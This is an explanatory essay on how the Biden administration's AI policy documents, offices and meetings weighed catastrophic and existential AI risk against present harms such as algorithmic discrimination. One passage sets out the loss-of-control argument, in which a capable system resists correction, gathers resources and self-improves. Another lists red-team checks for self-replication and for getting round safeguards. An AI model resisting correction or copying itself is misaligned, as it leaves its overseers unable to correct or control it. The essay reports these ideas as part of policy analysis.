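# Existential risk and present harms in the Biden administration's AI policy

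## The two kinds of risk, the offices involved and the documents a president can issue

Chatbots brought artificial intelligence (AI) to a mass public during Joe Biden's presidency (January 2021 to January 2025). His administration set out its AI policy mainly in four documents. The Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights (October 2022) stated non-binding principles. Executive Order 14110 (October 2023) assigned work to most of the government. Harris and Jaikaran (2024), in *Highlights of the 2023 Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence for Congress*, counted more than 100 actions for over 50 federal bodies. Memorandum M-24-10 (March 2024) gave federal agencies rules for their own use of AI, and a National Security Memorandum (October 2024) covered defence and intelligence.

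Officials writing these documents had to decide how to weigh disasters that future AI systems might cause against harms that existing systems were already causing. Researchers and campaigners had been arguing about the same choice for years, often using the same words to mean different things.

### Existential risk, catastrophic risk and present harms

Existential risk from AI is the risk that AI causes human extinction or permanently ruins humanity's prospects. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023), in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, describe it as a catastrophe from which humanity could not recover, such as extinction or a permanent dystopia.

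Loss of control is the case discussed most in the literature, and *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) lays out its steps. People find it hard to specify exactly what they want a machine to do, so a system may end up with a goal its makers didn't intend. Staying switched on and gathering resources will help it achieve whatever goal it has, so a capable system would tend to resist correction. According to the argument, nobody could regain control if the system also improved its own abilities until it far exceeded people at planning and persuasion, a condition theorists call superintelligence.

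Catastrophic risk is the risk of mass harm short of extinction, and government documents mostly use this category. The usual example is a biological attack in which an AI system gives an untrained person the knowledge to make a pathogen. Hendrycks and colleagues point to Aum Shinrikyo, the cult that killed 13 people in the Tokyo subway in 1995, as the kind of group that might attempt one. They also describe a 2022 experiment in which researchers changed a drug-discovery system to reward toxicity instead of penalising it. Within six hours it had generated 40,000 candidate chemical warfare agents, including the nerve agent VX. The experiment covered only the design step of an attack, which is still a long way from making and releasing a chemical.

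Present harms are injuries that AI systems already cause, such as discrimination, fraud, wrongful arrest, loss of benefits and intrusive surveillance. In the University of Washington's *Sky-is-falling scenarios distract from risks AI poses today*, the bioethicist Nancy Jecker gives the example of a prisoner who is not considered for parole because of a racist algorithm. Algorithmic discrimination is unjustified worse treatment by an automated system because of race, sex, disability or another protected trait. It affects people one at a time, but the total harm may be large. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, includes the opinion that practical safeguards would struggle to keep the cost of unfair discrimination below $20 billion a year.

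Few people keep these categories apart. Swoboda and colleagues found writers on both sides of the debate using "catastrophic", "extreme" and "existential" interchangeably. Definitions of "AI safety" vary too, and *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) documents how often people limit the field only or mainly to catastrophes from future systems. Officials, by contrast, used the words more broadly. In prepared remarks for Cuéllar and Prabhakar's *The Future of AI Governance* (2023), a public conversation in Washington, Biden's science adviser Arati Prabhakar applied "catastrophic" both to a cyberattack that unfolds in weeks and to decades of biased hiring and lending.

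### The argument over priorities

In May 2023, more than 100 professors of AI, along with company executives and other scholars, signed a one-sentence statement calling the risk of extinction from AI a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Volunteers who had helped collect the signatures answered critics in TIME. The most common complaint they had heard was that the statement distracted from present harms.

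One version of that complaint, made in The Wire Science, is that money and attention are finite, which the signatories seemed to concede when they chose the word "priority". Another version is about motive. The AI researcher Timnit Gebru, whom Swoboda and colleagues cite, sees the talk of extinction as a diversion by people who are investing heavily in AI companies. Jecker adds that most people in the technology industry don't need to worry that a biased algorithm will refuse them a job or a loan.

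Other critics question how likely an existential catastrophe is. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) argues that if the leading arguments for existential risk from AI are weaker than their supporters think, immediate harms from AI gain relative priority, as do poverty, global health and climate change. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) goes further and ranks "observable" risks above "speculative" ones as a matter of principle. The line between the two is harder to draw than this ranking implies, because one of the paper's observable risks, the loss of more than 300 million jobs, is a forecast.

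People who put catastrophic risk first argue that some catastrophes can't be undone. A government that fails to stop biased lending can still change the rule for later applicants and perhaps compensate earlier ones, but nobody would be left to help after an extinction. Even a disaster that people survive may leave little time to respond. Hendrycks and colleagues note that the omicron variant of COVID-19 had infected a quarter of the United States within 100 days of its detection. They cite an estimate that 30,000 people can already make new pathogens, and they expect AI assistants to multiply that number. They conceded in 2023 that AI was not yet advanced enough to contribute to every danger on their list, but argued that by the time it was, action might come too late.

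How much weight this deserves depends on how likely the disasters are, and there are no past cases of human extinction from which to estimate its likelihood. Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun, two of the field's leading scientists, differ greatly in their assessments, as Swoboda and colleagues observe, so at least one of them must be badly wrong.

There is some evidence on whether concern about extinction crowds out concern about present harms. Swoboda and colleagues examined critics' claims that talk of existential risk inflates investment, lets technology executives dominate the debate, allows companies to steer discussion towards the future and leads legislators to focus there too. They found little support for these causal claims. The success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for the investment boom, and California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed bills on deepfakes while vetoing one on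 catastrophic risk from the largest models. Search interest in AI ethics, and funding for groups that work on it, had held steady or grown.

This evidence is useful but not decisive, because attention to present harms held steady but might have grown faster without the extinction debate. One of the paper's authors works at the Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in AI development, so the paper is not independent of the dispute.

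Some writers deny that governments have to choose between addressing existential risk and addressing present harms. Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* treats extinction by a rogue AI as extremely unlikely, but holds that work on tangible problems would create checkpoints that lower that risk too. Swoboda and colleagues, who take existential risk more seriously, agree that regulating current harms may help to reduce it. Testing is the best example. Biden's executive order, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2023), defines "AI red-teaming" as a structured search for flaws, including discriminatory outputs and potential misuse. A company that has to test a model before release and answer for its failures is under pressure to reduce both kinds of risk.

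But the methods for addressing the two kinds of risk overlap only partly, so an official still has to divide a budget between them. Someone worried about discrimination might prioritize removing bias and toxicity from training data, but Swoboda and colleagues acknowledge that this would be ineffective on some models of existential risk. Expertise differs too, since an expert in fair lending is unlikely to know whether a chatbot's answer would help someone culture a virus.

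### The offices

The Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), one of several offices involved, wrote the AI Bill of Rights. Congress created OSTP in 1976 to give the president scientific and technical analysis. It helps coordinate research policy across agencies and settle their disputes, but it is an advisory body and does not regulate companies. Blevins (2023), in *The Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP)*, puts its 2023 appropriation at $7.96 million, which is small by federal standards. The Senate confirmed Prabhakar as OSTP's director in September 2022. She also sat in the Cabinet, and Biden was the first president to include a science adviser in it.

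The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) has far more leverage over the rest of the government. It prepares the president's budget, oversees agencies, reviews their significant regulations and clears executive orders before the president signs them. *Office of Management and Budget (OMB)* (Riccard, Brass and Schwemle, 2023) explains that the office also releases appropriated money to agencies in instalments, sometimes with conditions. These powers give agencies good reason to take an OMB memorandum seriously.

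The National Security Council, which Congress established in 1947, is the president's forum for defence, foreign policy and intelligence. The national security adviser runs its staff. The council routinely deals with weapons, cyberattacks and foreign rivals, so it was the natural body to handle the National Security Memorandum.

The Vice President is a member of that council by law but has no general power to order agencies to act. Kamala Harris's influence on AI policy came from the tasks Biden gave her and from her public platform, which she used with company executives in Washington and later in London. Bruce Reed, the deputy chief of staff for policy, coordinated the work across offices. His post had no regulatory power of its own, so his influence came from his access to the president and his ability to call other officials together. He also chaired a new White House AI Council under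 the executive order.

The Department of Commerce is outside the White House and had the most direct dealings with AI developers of any body on this list. It contains the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes technical standards and guidelines that companies generally adopt by choice. *Biden's Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence*, a summary by the law firm Crowell & Moring, lists two of the department's main tasks as producing guidelines for developing and deploying AI through NIST and collecting mandatory reports from companies building certain large models.

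OSTP and OMB tended to handle civil rights, while the National Security Council and Commerce tended to handle catastrophic risk. The division wasn't strict, since OSTP had its own national security team and Prabhakar spoke about bioweapons and mortgages in the same speech.

### What each document can bind

An executive order is a written directive from the president, mainly to officials and agencies. It can have the force of law only if it rests on a power granted by the Constitution or an act of Congress. Richards (2021), in *Executive Orders*, traces the modern test to *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, the 1952 case in which the Supreme Court struck down President Truman's seizure of most of the country's steel mills during the Korean War. Justice Robert Jackson wrote, in a concurring opinion that courts still use, that the president's power is greatest when Congress has authorised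 the action, uncertain when Congress has been silent, and weakest when the action goes against Congress's expressed or implied will.

A president can therefore impose a duty on private companies only where a statute lets him. Biden relied on the Defense Production Act for the reports from AI developers. This law, from the start of the Cold War, lets the president direct industry for national defence. Bloomberg Law's *Biden's AI Order Taps Cold War Crisis Powers for Tech Oversight* (2023) names OpenAI, Microsoft and Google among the firms that would have to disclose their training activities and safety-test results. Biden used another statute, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, for record-keeping about foreign customers who rent American computing power.

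At a hearing of the U.S. House of Representatives, one speaker challenged that reading of the Defense Production Act. The speaker argued that Congress had never authorised separate rules for AI, and that a law meant to secure critical goods in war or emergency had nothing to do with handing over test results.

The choice of statutes probably affected the balance between the two concerns. Emergency and defence laws let Biden impose new duties on companies whose models might help in an attack. To act against a private lender with a biased algorithm, he had to rely largely on existing civil-rights and consumer law and the agencies that enforce it. The order did not bind some of those agencies, because its definition of "agency" excludes independent regulators such as the Federal Trade Commission.

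An OMB memorandum has less effect on the private sector. *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Young, 2024), better known as M-24-10, stated that it governed only agencies' own use of AI and created no rights or obligations for the public. Shalanda Young, then OMB's director, included the independent regulators but excluded AI that forms part of a national security system. The memorandum would affect a company only if the company supplied an agency and its contract included the requirements.

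A national security memorandum covers much of what Young left out. It is a presidential directive under another name, and it binds the departments and intelligence agencies to which the president addresses it. The Department of Justice's *Legal Effectiveness of a Presidential Directive, as Compared to an Executive Order* concluded in 2000 that a directive has the same legal effect as an executive order. Like an order, a directive gives the president no new power over private firms.

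The same lawyers concluded that both kinds of document stay in force when a president leaves office, until a later president acts, which takes only a signature. Richards gives the example of a rule requiring federal contractors to notify employees that they need not join a union. George H. W. Bush imposed it in 1992, Bill Clinton revoked it in 1993, George W. Bush restored it in 2001, and Barack Obama revoked it again in 2009. The Congressional Research Service quotes an adviser to George W. Bush who said of another order that future presidents would "have to repeal or live with" it.

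The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) can replace its own memoranda in much the same way, and it rescinded and replaced M-24-10 under Biden's successor, Donald Trump. But Young had also based the memorandum on two acts of Congress, the AI in Government Act of 2020 and the Advancing American AI Act, which a president cannot revoke. Congress can protect an executive order by writing its terms into a statute, as it did with sanctions on Russia. Otherwise, revocation ends the order at once, though not necessarily everything that agencies have done under it. Three days after Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, he had to direct his advisers, in an order printed in the Federal Register (2025), to review the actions that agencies had taken under it.

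## 2021 to summer 2023: from the AI Bill of Rights to the companies' voluntary commitments

The first of the administration's four main AI documents dealt with civil rights and had the least legal force. On his first day in office, in January 2021, Biden ordered the federal government to root out inequity and advance racial justice, and OSTP treated its work on algorithms as part of that effort. Dangers such as AI-assisted weapons-making became prominent in the White House's dealings with AI companies only in 2023, after ChatGPT made the most advanced models famous.

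### Writing the AI Bill of Rights

Alondra Nelson, a sociologist who was deputy director for science and society at the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), announced the AI Bill of Rights project in an October 2021 article in Wired. The Institute for Advanced Study calls her the document's architect in *Biden's fmr. top AI adviser*. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, joined OSTP in May 2021 and spent 15 months there on the team that wrote the document.

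Venkatasubramanian described the process to Hendrix (2022), in *Unpacking the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*. The team held public sessions on subjects such as health and criminal justice, and met individually with companies and other groups, including some high-school activists. It formally requested comments on biometrics, the technology that identifies people from their faces, voices or other physical traits. It also consulted agencies across the government, which took a long time because the team wanted all of them to be comfortable with the text.

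Alex Engler, a Brookings Institution researcher who took part in the same interview, thought the effort mattered. Donald Trump's first administration had issued two significant executive orders on AI and paid for new research institutes, but in Engler's view it had never broadly addressed the harm that algorithms could do to civil liberties. He sympathised with people who were tired of reading AI ethics statements, but thought one from the White House was fundamentally different.

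The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* (2022) applies its principles to all automated systems that could meaningfully affect people's rights, opportunities or access to important services, whether or not they use AI. Venkatasubramanian explained why in Brown University's *Brown computer scientist aims to protect people* (2022), arguing that if a score from an Excel spreadsheet keeps someone in jail before trial, that is as bad as a sophisticated AI system doing the same thing.

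This approach suits present harms because officials can trace an injury back to the system that caused it. It is harder to apply to a model whose main danger is that someone might one day use it to make a weapon.

### The five principles

The first principle is that systems should be safe and effective. OSTP wanted developers to test them before use, monitor them afterwards and be prepared not to deploy them. One of its examples was a model for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, that hundreds of hospitals had adopted. An independent study found that the model performed worse than its designer claimed and wore out staff with false alarms.

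The second is protection from algorithmic discrimination. OSTP described a hiring tool that had learned from the records of a mostly male workforce and marked down résumés containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain". OSTP asked developers to look for such disparities before and after release, and to check for proxies, meaning data that reveal a person's race or sex indirectly.

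Under the third principle, data privacy, developers should collect only the data they need and, where possible, ask permission to use it. OSTP gave the example of breathing machines for sleep apnoea that sent usage records to insurers without the patients' knowledge. An insurer could then refuse to pay for a machine if the patient had not used it enough.

Under the fourth principle, notice and explanation, people would be told when an automated system affects them and why it reached its result. In one case, a lawyer could not work out why an older disabled client had lost home care paid for by Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. The lawyer learned only from a witness in court that the state had adopted a new algorithm to decide eligibility.

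Fifth, people should be able to opt out of an automated system where appropriate and reach a human who can fix its mistakes. OSTP gave the example of a patient whose hospital's software confused her medication history with her dog's. Even after she found out what had gone wrong, her doctors were afraid to override the system, and she went without pain relief.

Safety comes first on the list, but OSTP mostly had everyday failures in mind, and none of its safety examples involves mass casualties. Besides the sepsis model, they were a content filter that silenced Black people who quoted racist messages to criticise them, a tracking device that stalkers used, a policing algorithm, apps that make fake nude images, and cameras that wrongly cost delivery drivers their bonuses.

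Some readers who worried about existential risk noticed that OSTP had left systems like GPT out of its list of examples of automated systems. *Summary of the AI Bill of Rights and Policy Implications*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that OSTP's definition of an automated system seems to cover even artificial general intelligence, a hypothetical AI that could match people at most intellectual work. But its author found the omission suspicious and thought it was probably deliberate.

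The text only weakly supports that suspicion. OSTP said its list did not limit the scope of the principles, which extended to systems that did not exist yet. The apps that make fake nudes are a form of generative AI. OSTP also published the document in October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, when far fewer people had used a language model.

### A document without legal force

OSTP stated near the start of the AI Bill of Rights that the document was non-binding and not government policy. Nobody could sue under it, and agencies did not have to follow it. Fortune's *Biden warns tech execs that sell A.I. products* (2023) pointed out that it contained no specific enforcement actions.

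Some agencies announced steps alongside the Blueprint. According to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Key Actions to Advance Tech Accountability* (2022), the Department of Labor was stepping up enforcement of rules that make employers report certain surveillance of workers. The White House also listed guidance on hiring algorithms and disability law that had come out five months earlier from the Department of Justice and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal law against job discrimination. A companion page, the White House's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* (2022), called the agencies' commitments "only a down payment".

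Existing law left gaps that the principles could not close. Engler gave Hendrix the example of HireVue, which sells hiring software. The EEOC could act against an employer that used a discriminatory product, but not against the vendor that made it and might have sold it to many other employers.

The widest exemptions were for the police, the armed forces and the intelligence agencies. OSTP wrote that its principles did not limit any lawful activity by these bodies. It accepted that the police might need to withhold notice to protect their sources and methods. It pointed to the defence and intelligence agencies' own ethical principles, which the AI Bill of Rights could inform "where feasible".

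These exemptions are striking because many of OSTP's examples came from policing. It cited facial recognition that contributed to wrongful arrests, and a system that put people on a watch list for gun violence without explanation. It also described a feedback loop in which an algorithm learned from past arrests and kept sending officers back to the same neighbourhoods, whether or not those had the most crime.

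ReNika Moore of the American Civil Liberties Union told The Record that the government had to enforce the rights in law enforcement and national security, where she said harms were more common and more severe for marginalised groups. Venkatasubramanian also thought the work on policing was unfinished. He explained that police use some AI tools during investigations, and that courts may never scrutinise these tools as they do evidence at trial.

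### ChatGPT in the Oval Office

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and GPT-4, a more capable model, in March 2023. Several people who had advised the White House told Diamond for the June 2023 CNN report *From ChatGPT to executive orders* that they had worried the administration was paying too little attention to AI after the AI Bill of Rights. They thought this had changed by the time of the report.

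One reason was a demonstration in the Oval Office, which Prabhakar, by then OSTP's director, described to Wired in 2024. Biden had recently given Bruce Springsteen a medal and joked about a lawsuit between Springsteen's home state, New Jersey, and his own, Delaware. Prabhakar's team asked ChatGPT to explain the case to a first grader, then write a legal brief about it, and then turn it into a Springsteen song. They also generated a picture of Biden's dog behind the president's desk. Wired dates the demonstration to March 2023, and Diamond dates it to early April.

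The performance was light-hearted, but the meeting also covered cybersecurity and jobs. Both articles mention fears of human extinction as background, but neither reports that extinction or biological weapons came up there. Prabhakar told Wired that Biden changed afterwards mainly in having a greater sense of urgency.

Biden continued to talk about rights when he met his council of science advisers on 4 April. According to the White House transcript, he cited the AI Bill of Rights as a way to build protections into AI systems from the start. His concerns included bias, disinformation and privacy, as well as risks to the economy and national security. He answered "It could be" when a reporter asked if AI was dangerous.

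Officials were soon meeting two or three times a week under the direction of the chief of staff's office. According to Diamond, they discussed misinformation, cybersecurity, economic change and equity. The national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, had a team working on the cybersecurity risks, and OMB was preparing guidance on agencies' own use of AI. The administration was thus working on security and rights at the same time.

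### The May meeting with four chief executives

On 4 May 2023 Harris met Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Sundar Pichai of Google, and Biden dropped in. The White House (2023) also listed among the attendees Sullivan, Reed, Prabhakar, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo, Chief of Staff Jeff Zients, and the president's advisers on domestic and economic policy.

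Officials told the executives they had to reduce "current and potential risks" to individuals, society and national security. The summary lists safety, security, civil rights, privacy, jobs and democratic values without ranking them. According to the summary, officials also asked the companies to follow the AI Bill of Rights and NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide to finding and reducing the risks of AI systems.

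The discussion covered three narrower subjects: the need for companies to be more open about their systems, for someone to be able to check that the systems were safe and effective, and for developers to protect them from attackers. All three could help address either existential risk or present harms.

Tech Newsday's *White House schedules meeting with top AI CEOs* reported that Prabhakar's invitation had promised a frank discussion of the risks in "current and near-term" AI development. That wording covers AI-assisted attacks more easily than a distant superintelligence. After the meeting, Harris said the companies had an ethical, moral and legal responsibility for the safety of their products. She added that every company had to obey existing laws, as Smithsonian Magazine's *White House Urges A.I. Leaders to Consider the Technology’s Risks* reported.

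Nobody from a civil-rights group, a union or a consumer organisation was on the list of participants. Biden consulted people outside industry on 20 June, when he met academics and other experts in San Francisco. In comments that the American Presidency Project reproduces from Reuters, he promised to protect rights and privacy, address bias and misinformation, and make sure AI systems were safe before release.

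### The eight voluntary commitments

On 21 July the White House announced commitments from seven companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The full text, *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (White House, 2023), contains eight commitments, which are sorted below by the kind of harm they address.

| Commitment | Biological, cyber and other severe risks | Bias, privacy and deception |
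|---|---|---|
| 1. Test models by red-teaming | Weapons, cyberattacks, control of physical systems, self-replication | Bias and discrimination |
| 2. Share information with governments and other companies | Dangerous capabilities and attempts to get round safeguards | "Trust and safety risks", with no definition |
| 3. Guard unreleased model weights | Theft or leaks of powerful models | None named |
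| 4. Reward outsiders who report flaws | Unsafe behaviour of any kind | Unsafe behaviour of any kind |
| 5. Help users recognise AI-generated audio and images | None named | Deception |
| 6. Publish reports on new models | Results of tests for dangerous capabilities, where disclosure is responsible | Effects on fairness and bias |
| 7. Research societal risks | AI safety research in general | Bias, discrimination, privacy and harm to children |
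| 8. Use AI on large social problems | Defence against cyber threats | None named |

The second and third commitments apply more to severe risks. The third protects model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who copies them can run the model without the company's controls. The fifth and seventh apply more to present harms. The first, fourth and sixth could apply to both, and the eighth is mainly a promise to use AI on problems like cancer detection and climate change.

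The commitments cover severe risks in more detail than present harms, although a count of them suggests an even balance. Companies agreed to examine five areas closely in red-teaming. Four are biological, chemical and radiological weapons; cyberattacks; a model's use of tools and physical systems; and its ability to copy itself. The fifth is societal risk, such as bias. Self-replication is the closest of these to existential risk, because a system that could copy itself would be harder to switch off. The White House didn't mention extinction or loss of control in the text.

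The promises on bias were vaguer. Companies agreed to give it "significant attention" in testing, report on it and prioritise research into it, but they set no limit on how much worse a model could treat one group than another. They set no numerical limits for the severe risks either, but they did promise specific security measures, such as giving access to model weights only to staff whose jobs required it.

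Another limit matters more for people whom AI was already harming. Commitments that mention particular models apply only to generative models more powerful overall than GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude 2 and any others that companies had released by then. Most of the systems in the AI Bill of Rights, such as the sepsis model or the benefits algorithm, weren't generative models, so an older tool could go on rejecting women's résumés without its maker breaking any promise about testing.

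The commitments also omit some of the rights that OSTP had proposed. They provide for labels on AI-generated pictures, which are a form of notice, but not for telling a borrower why a bank refused a loan or giving a patient access to a human who can correct a mistake. OSTP had wanted not deploying a system to be a possible outcome of testing. The companies promised to test their models and publish reports, but the commitments do not require them to hold back a model that does badly.

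All of this was voluntary. The companies intended to keep the commitments until regulations on much the same issues came into force, and the White House called them a first step towards binding obligations. Ben Buchanan, the White House special adviser on AI, defended the approach in an interview with the Washington AI Network (2024), noting that companies had since published lengthy reports on their tests of major models. He argued that anyone could use these reports to hold the companies to their word. But people can do this only for failures that a company discloses or an outsider can detect.

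Prabhakar was more cautious about what companies would do voluntarily. In Fortune's *White House science adviser says new safeguards against A.I. risks*, an Associated Press interview from August 2023, she said the market limits how far any company can go, even with good intentions. She said the commitments were "only one part of it" and that the government had to do its share.

### Harris's meeting with consumer, labour and civil-rights leaders

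Nine days before the announcement, on 12 July, Harris had met ten leaders from outside industry. The White House named the heads of these organisations:

- the Center for Democracy and Technology and Upturn, which work on technology and civil rights
- the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, and UnidosUS, a Latino civil-rights organisation
- the National Fair Housing Alliance
- the Disability Rights Education & Defense Fund
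- AARP, which represents older Americans
- the AFL-CIO, the country's largest federation of unions
- the Cyber Civil Rights Initiative, which campaigns against online abuse
- Encode Justice, a youth group concerned with AI

Prabhakar joined Harris, along with domestic policy adviser Neera Tanden and Gender Policy Council director Jen Klein. CyberScoop's *Civil society, labor and rights groups express concerns about AI* reported that staff from the National Security Council, the National Economic Council and OMB also attended. Harris led both this meeting and the one in May, but more of the administration's most senior people, including Biden, had attended the May meeting.

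The leaders described harms that were already happening. Criminals were using AI to defraud older people, and biased algorithms were denying women job interviews. Automated trackers in warehouses pushed workers to skip breaks and move so fast that they risked injury. People who attended told CyberScoop they also discussed deepfakes (convincing fake recordings or images) and systems that decide who receives public benefits.

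The AFL-CIO's president, Liz Shuler, emphasised that AI would profoundly change people's relationship to work. A colleague told CyberScoop that AI had already increased surveillance of many women and workers of colour, made their jobs less skilled or eliminated those jobs.

Officials and participants agreed that more work was "urgently needed" on safeguards consistent with the AI Bill of Rights, including work to prevent AI tools from causing harm or discrimination. The summary includes no deadline or commitment to a particular rule. Alexandra Reeve Givens, who led the Center for Democracy and Technology, told CyberScoop that the White House gave no immediate response to concerns about police use of AI, an area where OSTP had made large exceptions.

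The civil-society groups left without a specific promise, which looks weak next to the companies' eight written commitments. The comparison is not entirely fair, because the companies could promise to change how they tested their own products, whereas the groups were asking the government to act. OMB was already drafting rules for federal agencies that could address some of the groups' complaints about public benefits, and Reeve Givens thought consumer protection was clearly very important to Harris. Over the following months, civil-rights organisations wrote letters asking for binding rules.

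### What officials said about priorities

Prabhakar came closest to explaining how officials weighed the two concerns. In 2024, Wired asked her which issues in the later executive order had engaged Biden most after the demonstration. She did not choose one, and said officials had "deliberately" dealt with a broad set of categories because the risks would affect different people in different ways and over different timelines. Her list included fraud, safety and security, civil rights, privacy, and harm to workers.

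She had taken much the same position in the summer of 2023. When the Associated Press asked which uses of AI worried her, she first mentioned people tricking chatbots into explaining how to build a weapon, which she called an obvious concern, and then the "more subtle" harms of bias, wrongful arrests of Black people and loss of privacy. She was distinguishing harms by how easily people notice them, and did not say which were worse. She recalled the same range of issues in E&E News' *Her job* and said, "All of those had to be dealt with."

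Buchanan also avoided ranking the risks. He told the Washington AI Network that companies had agreed to test for security threats "but also" for societal risks, bias and discrimination. When the interviewer asked about "doomsdayers" such as Elon Musk, he replied that the White House had talked to Musk about risks and benefits, as it had with other heads of AI companies. He added that the administration was not trying to make Americans feel more or less positive about the technology. This interview and Prabhakar's with Wired both date from 2024, so they are better evidence of how officials later explained the policy than of what they thought in mid-2023.

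At the July meeting Harris called the choice between advancing innovation and protecting the public a "false choice". She was not comparing extinction with discrimination. Officials there referred to "current and potential risks", almost the same phrase they had used with the chief executives in May.

Reed attended both the Oval Office demonstration and the May meeting. Diamond does not quote him, and the White House summary does not record what he said, so neither is evidence that he ranked one concern above another.

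None of these interviews, summaries and news reports describes officials disagreeing about whether to put catastrophic risk or present harms first. Venkatasubramanian came closest when he told Hendrix that early work on the AI Bill of Rights met "a lot of internal reaction", with colleagues asking why the team was being so negative about technology. That argument took place before ChatGPT existed and was about whether to dwell on AI's harms at all.

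This is thin evidence of a dispute, but it doesn't prove that officials agreed in private. White House staff write meeting summaries to present a common position, and serving officials rarely criticise colleagues in interviews. A simpler possible explanation for the shift in emphasis between October 2022 and July 2023 is that the two texts had different origins. OSTP had spent a year asking the public how automated decisions affected them. The commitments came from talks with companies that built the largest models, and covered what those companies would do with their next ones.

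## August to October 2023: civil-rights groups press for a binding AI Bill of Rights

When the White House announced the companies' voluntary commitments on 21 July 2023, it also said it was preparing an executive order on AI. Civil-rights groups saw the order as a chance to make the AI Bill of Rights legally binding. Some had already asked for this in a letter on 13 June. Between August and October they wrote again, separately and in coalitions, and members of Congress joined them.

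The five main letters described harms that AI had already caused and asked for rules to prevent more. None of them mentioned human extinction or asked Biden to stop working on catastrophic risk.

### The coalition letter of 3 August

The Center for American Progress (2023), a progressive think tank, wrote to Biden and Harris on 3 August with eight other organisations: the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, the Center for Democracy and Technology, Data & Society, the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, the NAACP, Public Citizen, Public Knowledge and UnidosUS. Harris had met the heads of three of them in July. The groups sent copies to Reed, Prabhakar, Young and Sullivan, among others, so the letter reached both the national security adviser and officials who dealt with civil rights.

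The groups' central demand was that the federal government not use an AI system unless it was "shown to be effective, safe, and nondiscriminatory". This would put the burden of proof on the agency, which would have to test a system before buying or using it and stop using any existing system that failed. Normally, a person wronged by an algorithm must find out about it and then complain.

The rule would also cover contractors and grantees. A city police department that bought facial-recognition software with a federal grant, for example, would have to meet the same standard as the FBI. The groups pointed out that the government is the country's largest employer and one of its largest buyers of technology. Biden could therefore influence the market without a new law, because a company that fixed a product for federal customers might well sell the fixed version to everyone else.

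The groups defined proof most fully for discrimination. They wanted developers to use representative data, independent assessors to report their findings in plain language, and agencies to look for disparities before and after deployment. They asked for similar requirements under the other four principles of the AI Bill of Rights. But they did not say how large a disparity would disqualify a system, or how rare its errors had to be. They expected OMB to write detailed instructions for each principle.

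The civil-rights groups thought OMB's guidance would not be enough without an executive order behind it, and that NIST's voluntary risk framework was no substitute for one. They wanted agencies to submit plans within 90 days and comply fully within a year. They also wanted no exemptions for any part of the government, including the police and the intelligence agencies, to which OSTP had given its widest exemptions.

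### The ACLU and Upturn

The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) wrote to Harris on the same day. In *Centering Equity, Safety, and Non-Discrimination in an Executive Order on AI* (2023), the ACLU's national political director, Deirdre Schifeling, urged the White House to address harms that were "occurring now". She gave examples from housing, hiring and policing, where police had wrongfully arrested at least five Black men after faulty facial-recognition matches. On national security, she complained that the public knew almost nothing about the systems agencies were using to decide whom to watch.

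Schifeling wanted agencies to use their existing powers to apply the principles to private companies as well as the government. Each agency that enforces civil-rights law would write a plan for pursuing discriminatory uses of AI. She cited the Justice Department's settlement with Meta over housing advertisements as an example of what existing law could achieve. Agencies would also set standards for audits, use their spending to influence state and local programmes, and study how companies were using AI.

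Upturn's *Advancing Anti-Discrimination Testing in an Artificial Intelligence Executive Order* (2023) followed four days later and was the most technical of the letters. The Algorithmic Justice League, Data & Society, the Electronic Privacy Information Center and Fight for the Future also signed it. The five groups observed that many proposals require audits but don't specify what should happen when an audit finds discrimination.

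The groups drew on research into "model multiplicity", the finding that developers can often build several models that are equally accurate overall but make different mistakes. Two models might predict loan defaults equally well, for instance, while one rejects far fewer creditworthy Black applicants. The groups wanted agencies to explore ways to make companies search for and adopt the less discriminatory model. An agency using this approach would ask whether a fairer model of the same quality was available, without having to decide how much disparity is acceptable in general.

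Upturn and its allies also proposed a technology office in the Justice Department's Civil Rights Division. The government has long used undercover testers to catch landlords and lenders who discriminate, and the new office would develop similar tests for algorithms. Fourth, they demanded that OMB require agencies to test their own systems for discrimination and look for fairer alternatives.

Testing of this kind creates a problem for privacy. A company can't check whether its software treats Black and white applicants differently unless it knows or can guess each applicant's race. Upturn therefore wanted companies to "collect, infer, and protect" sensitive demographic data, while the coalition of 3 August wanted agencies and contractors to collect as little data as possible. Data & Society signed both letters. The demands are compatible if officials write an exception for testing. The following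 winter, the federal government's AI advisers were planning a recommendation on this tension, according to NAIAC's *Meeting Minutes* (2024).

### More than 60 groups, then 16 members of Congress

On 5 September the Center for American Progress (2023) and its partners sent Biden and Harris a shorter letter with 63 names on it, two of which appear to belong to the same Missouri voting-rights coalition. All nine organisations from the August letter signed again. The new signatories included three large unions, the National Organization for Women, the National Disability Rights Network, Muslim Advocates, the Brennan Center for Justice and the National Urban League, which had sent its own letter on 8 August. The ACLU was not among them.

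The demands in the second letter had hardly changed, apart from a mention of antitrust law, but the groups were blunter about what they would accept. They wrote that they "would not consider it sufficient" for Biden merely to include the AI Bill of Rights in OMB's guidance or tell agencies to use NIST's framework. The letter mainly served to show how broad the coalition was, and it gave sympathetic politicians something to cite.

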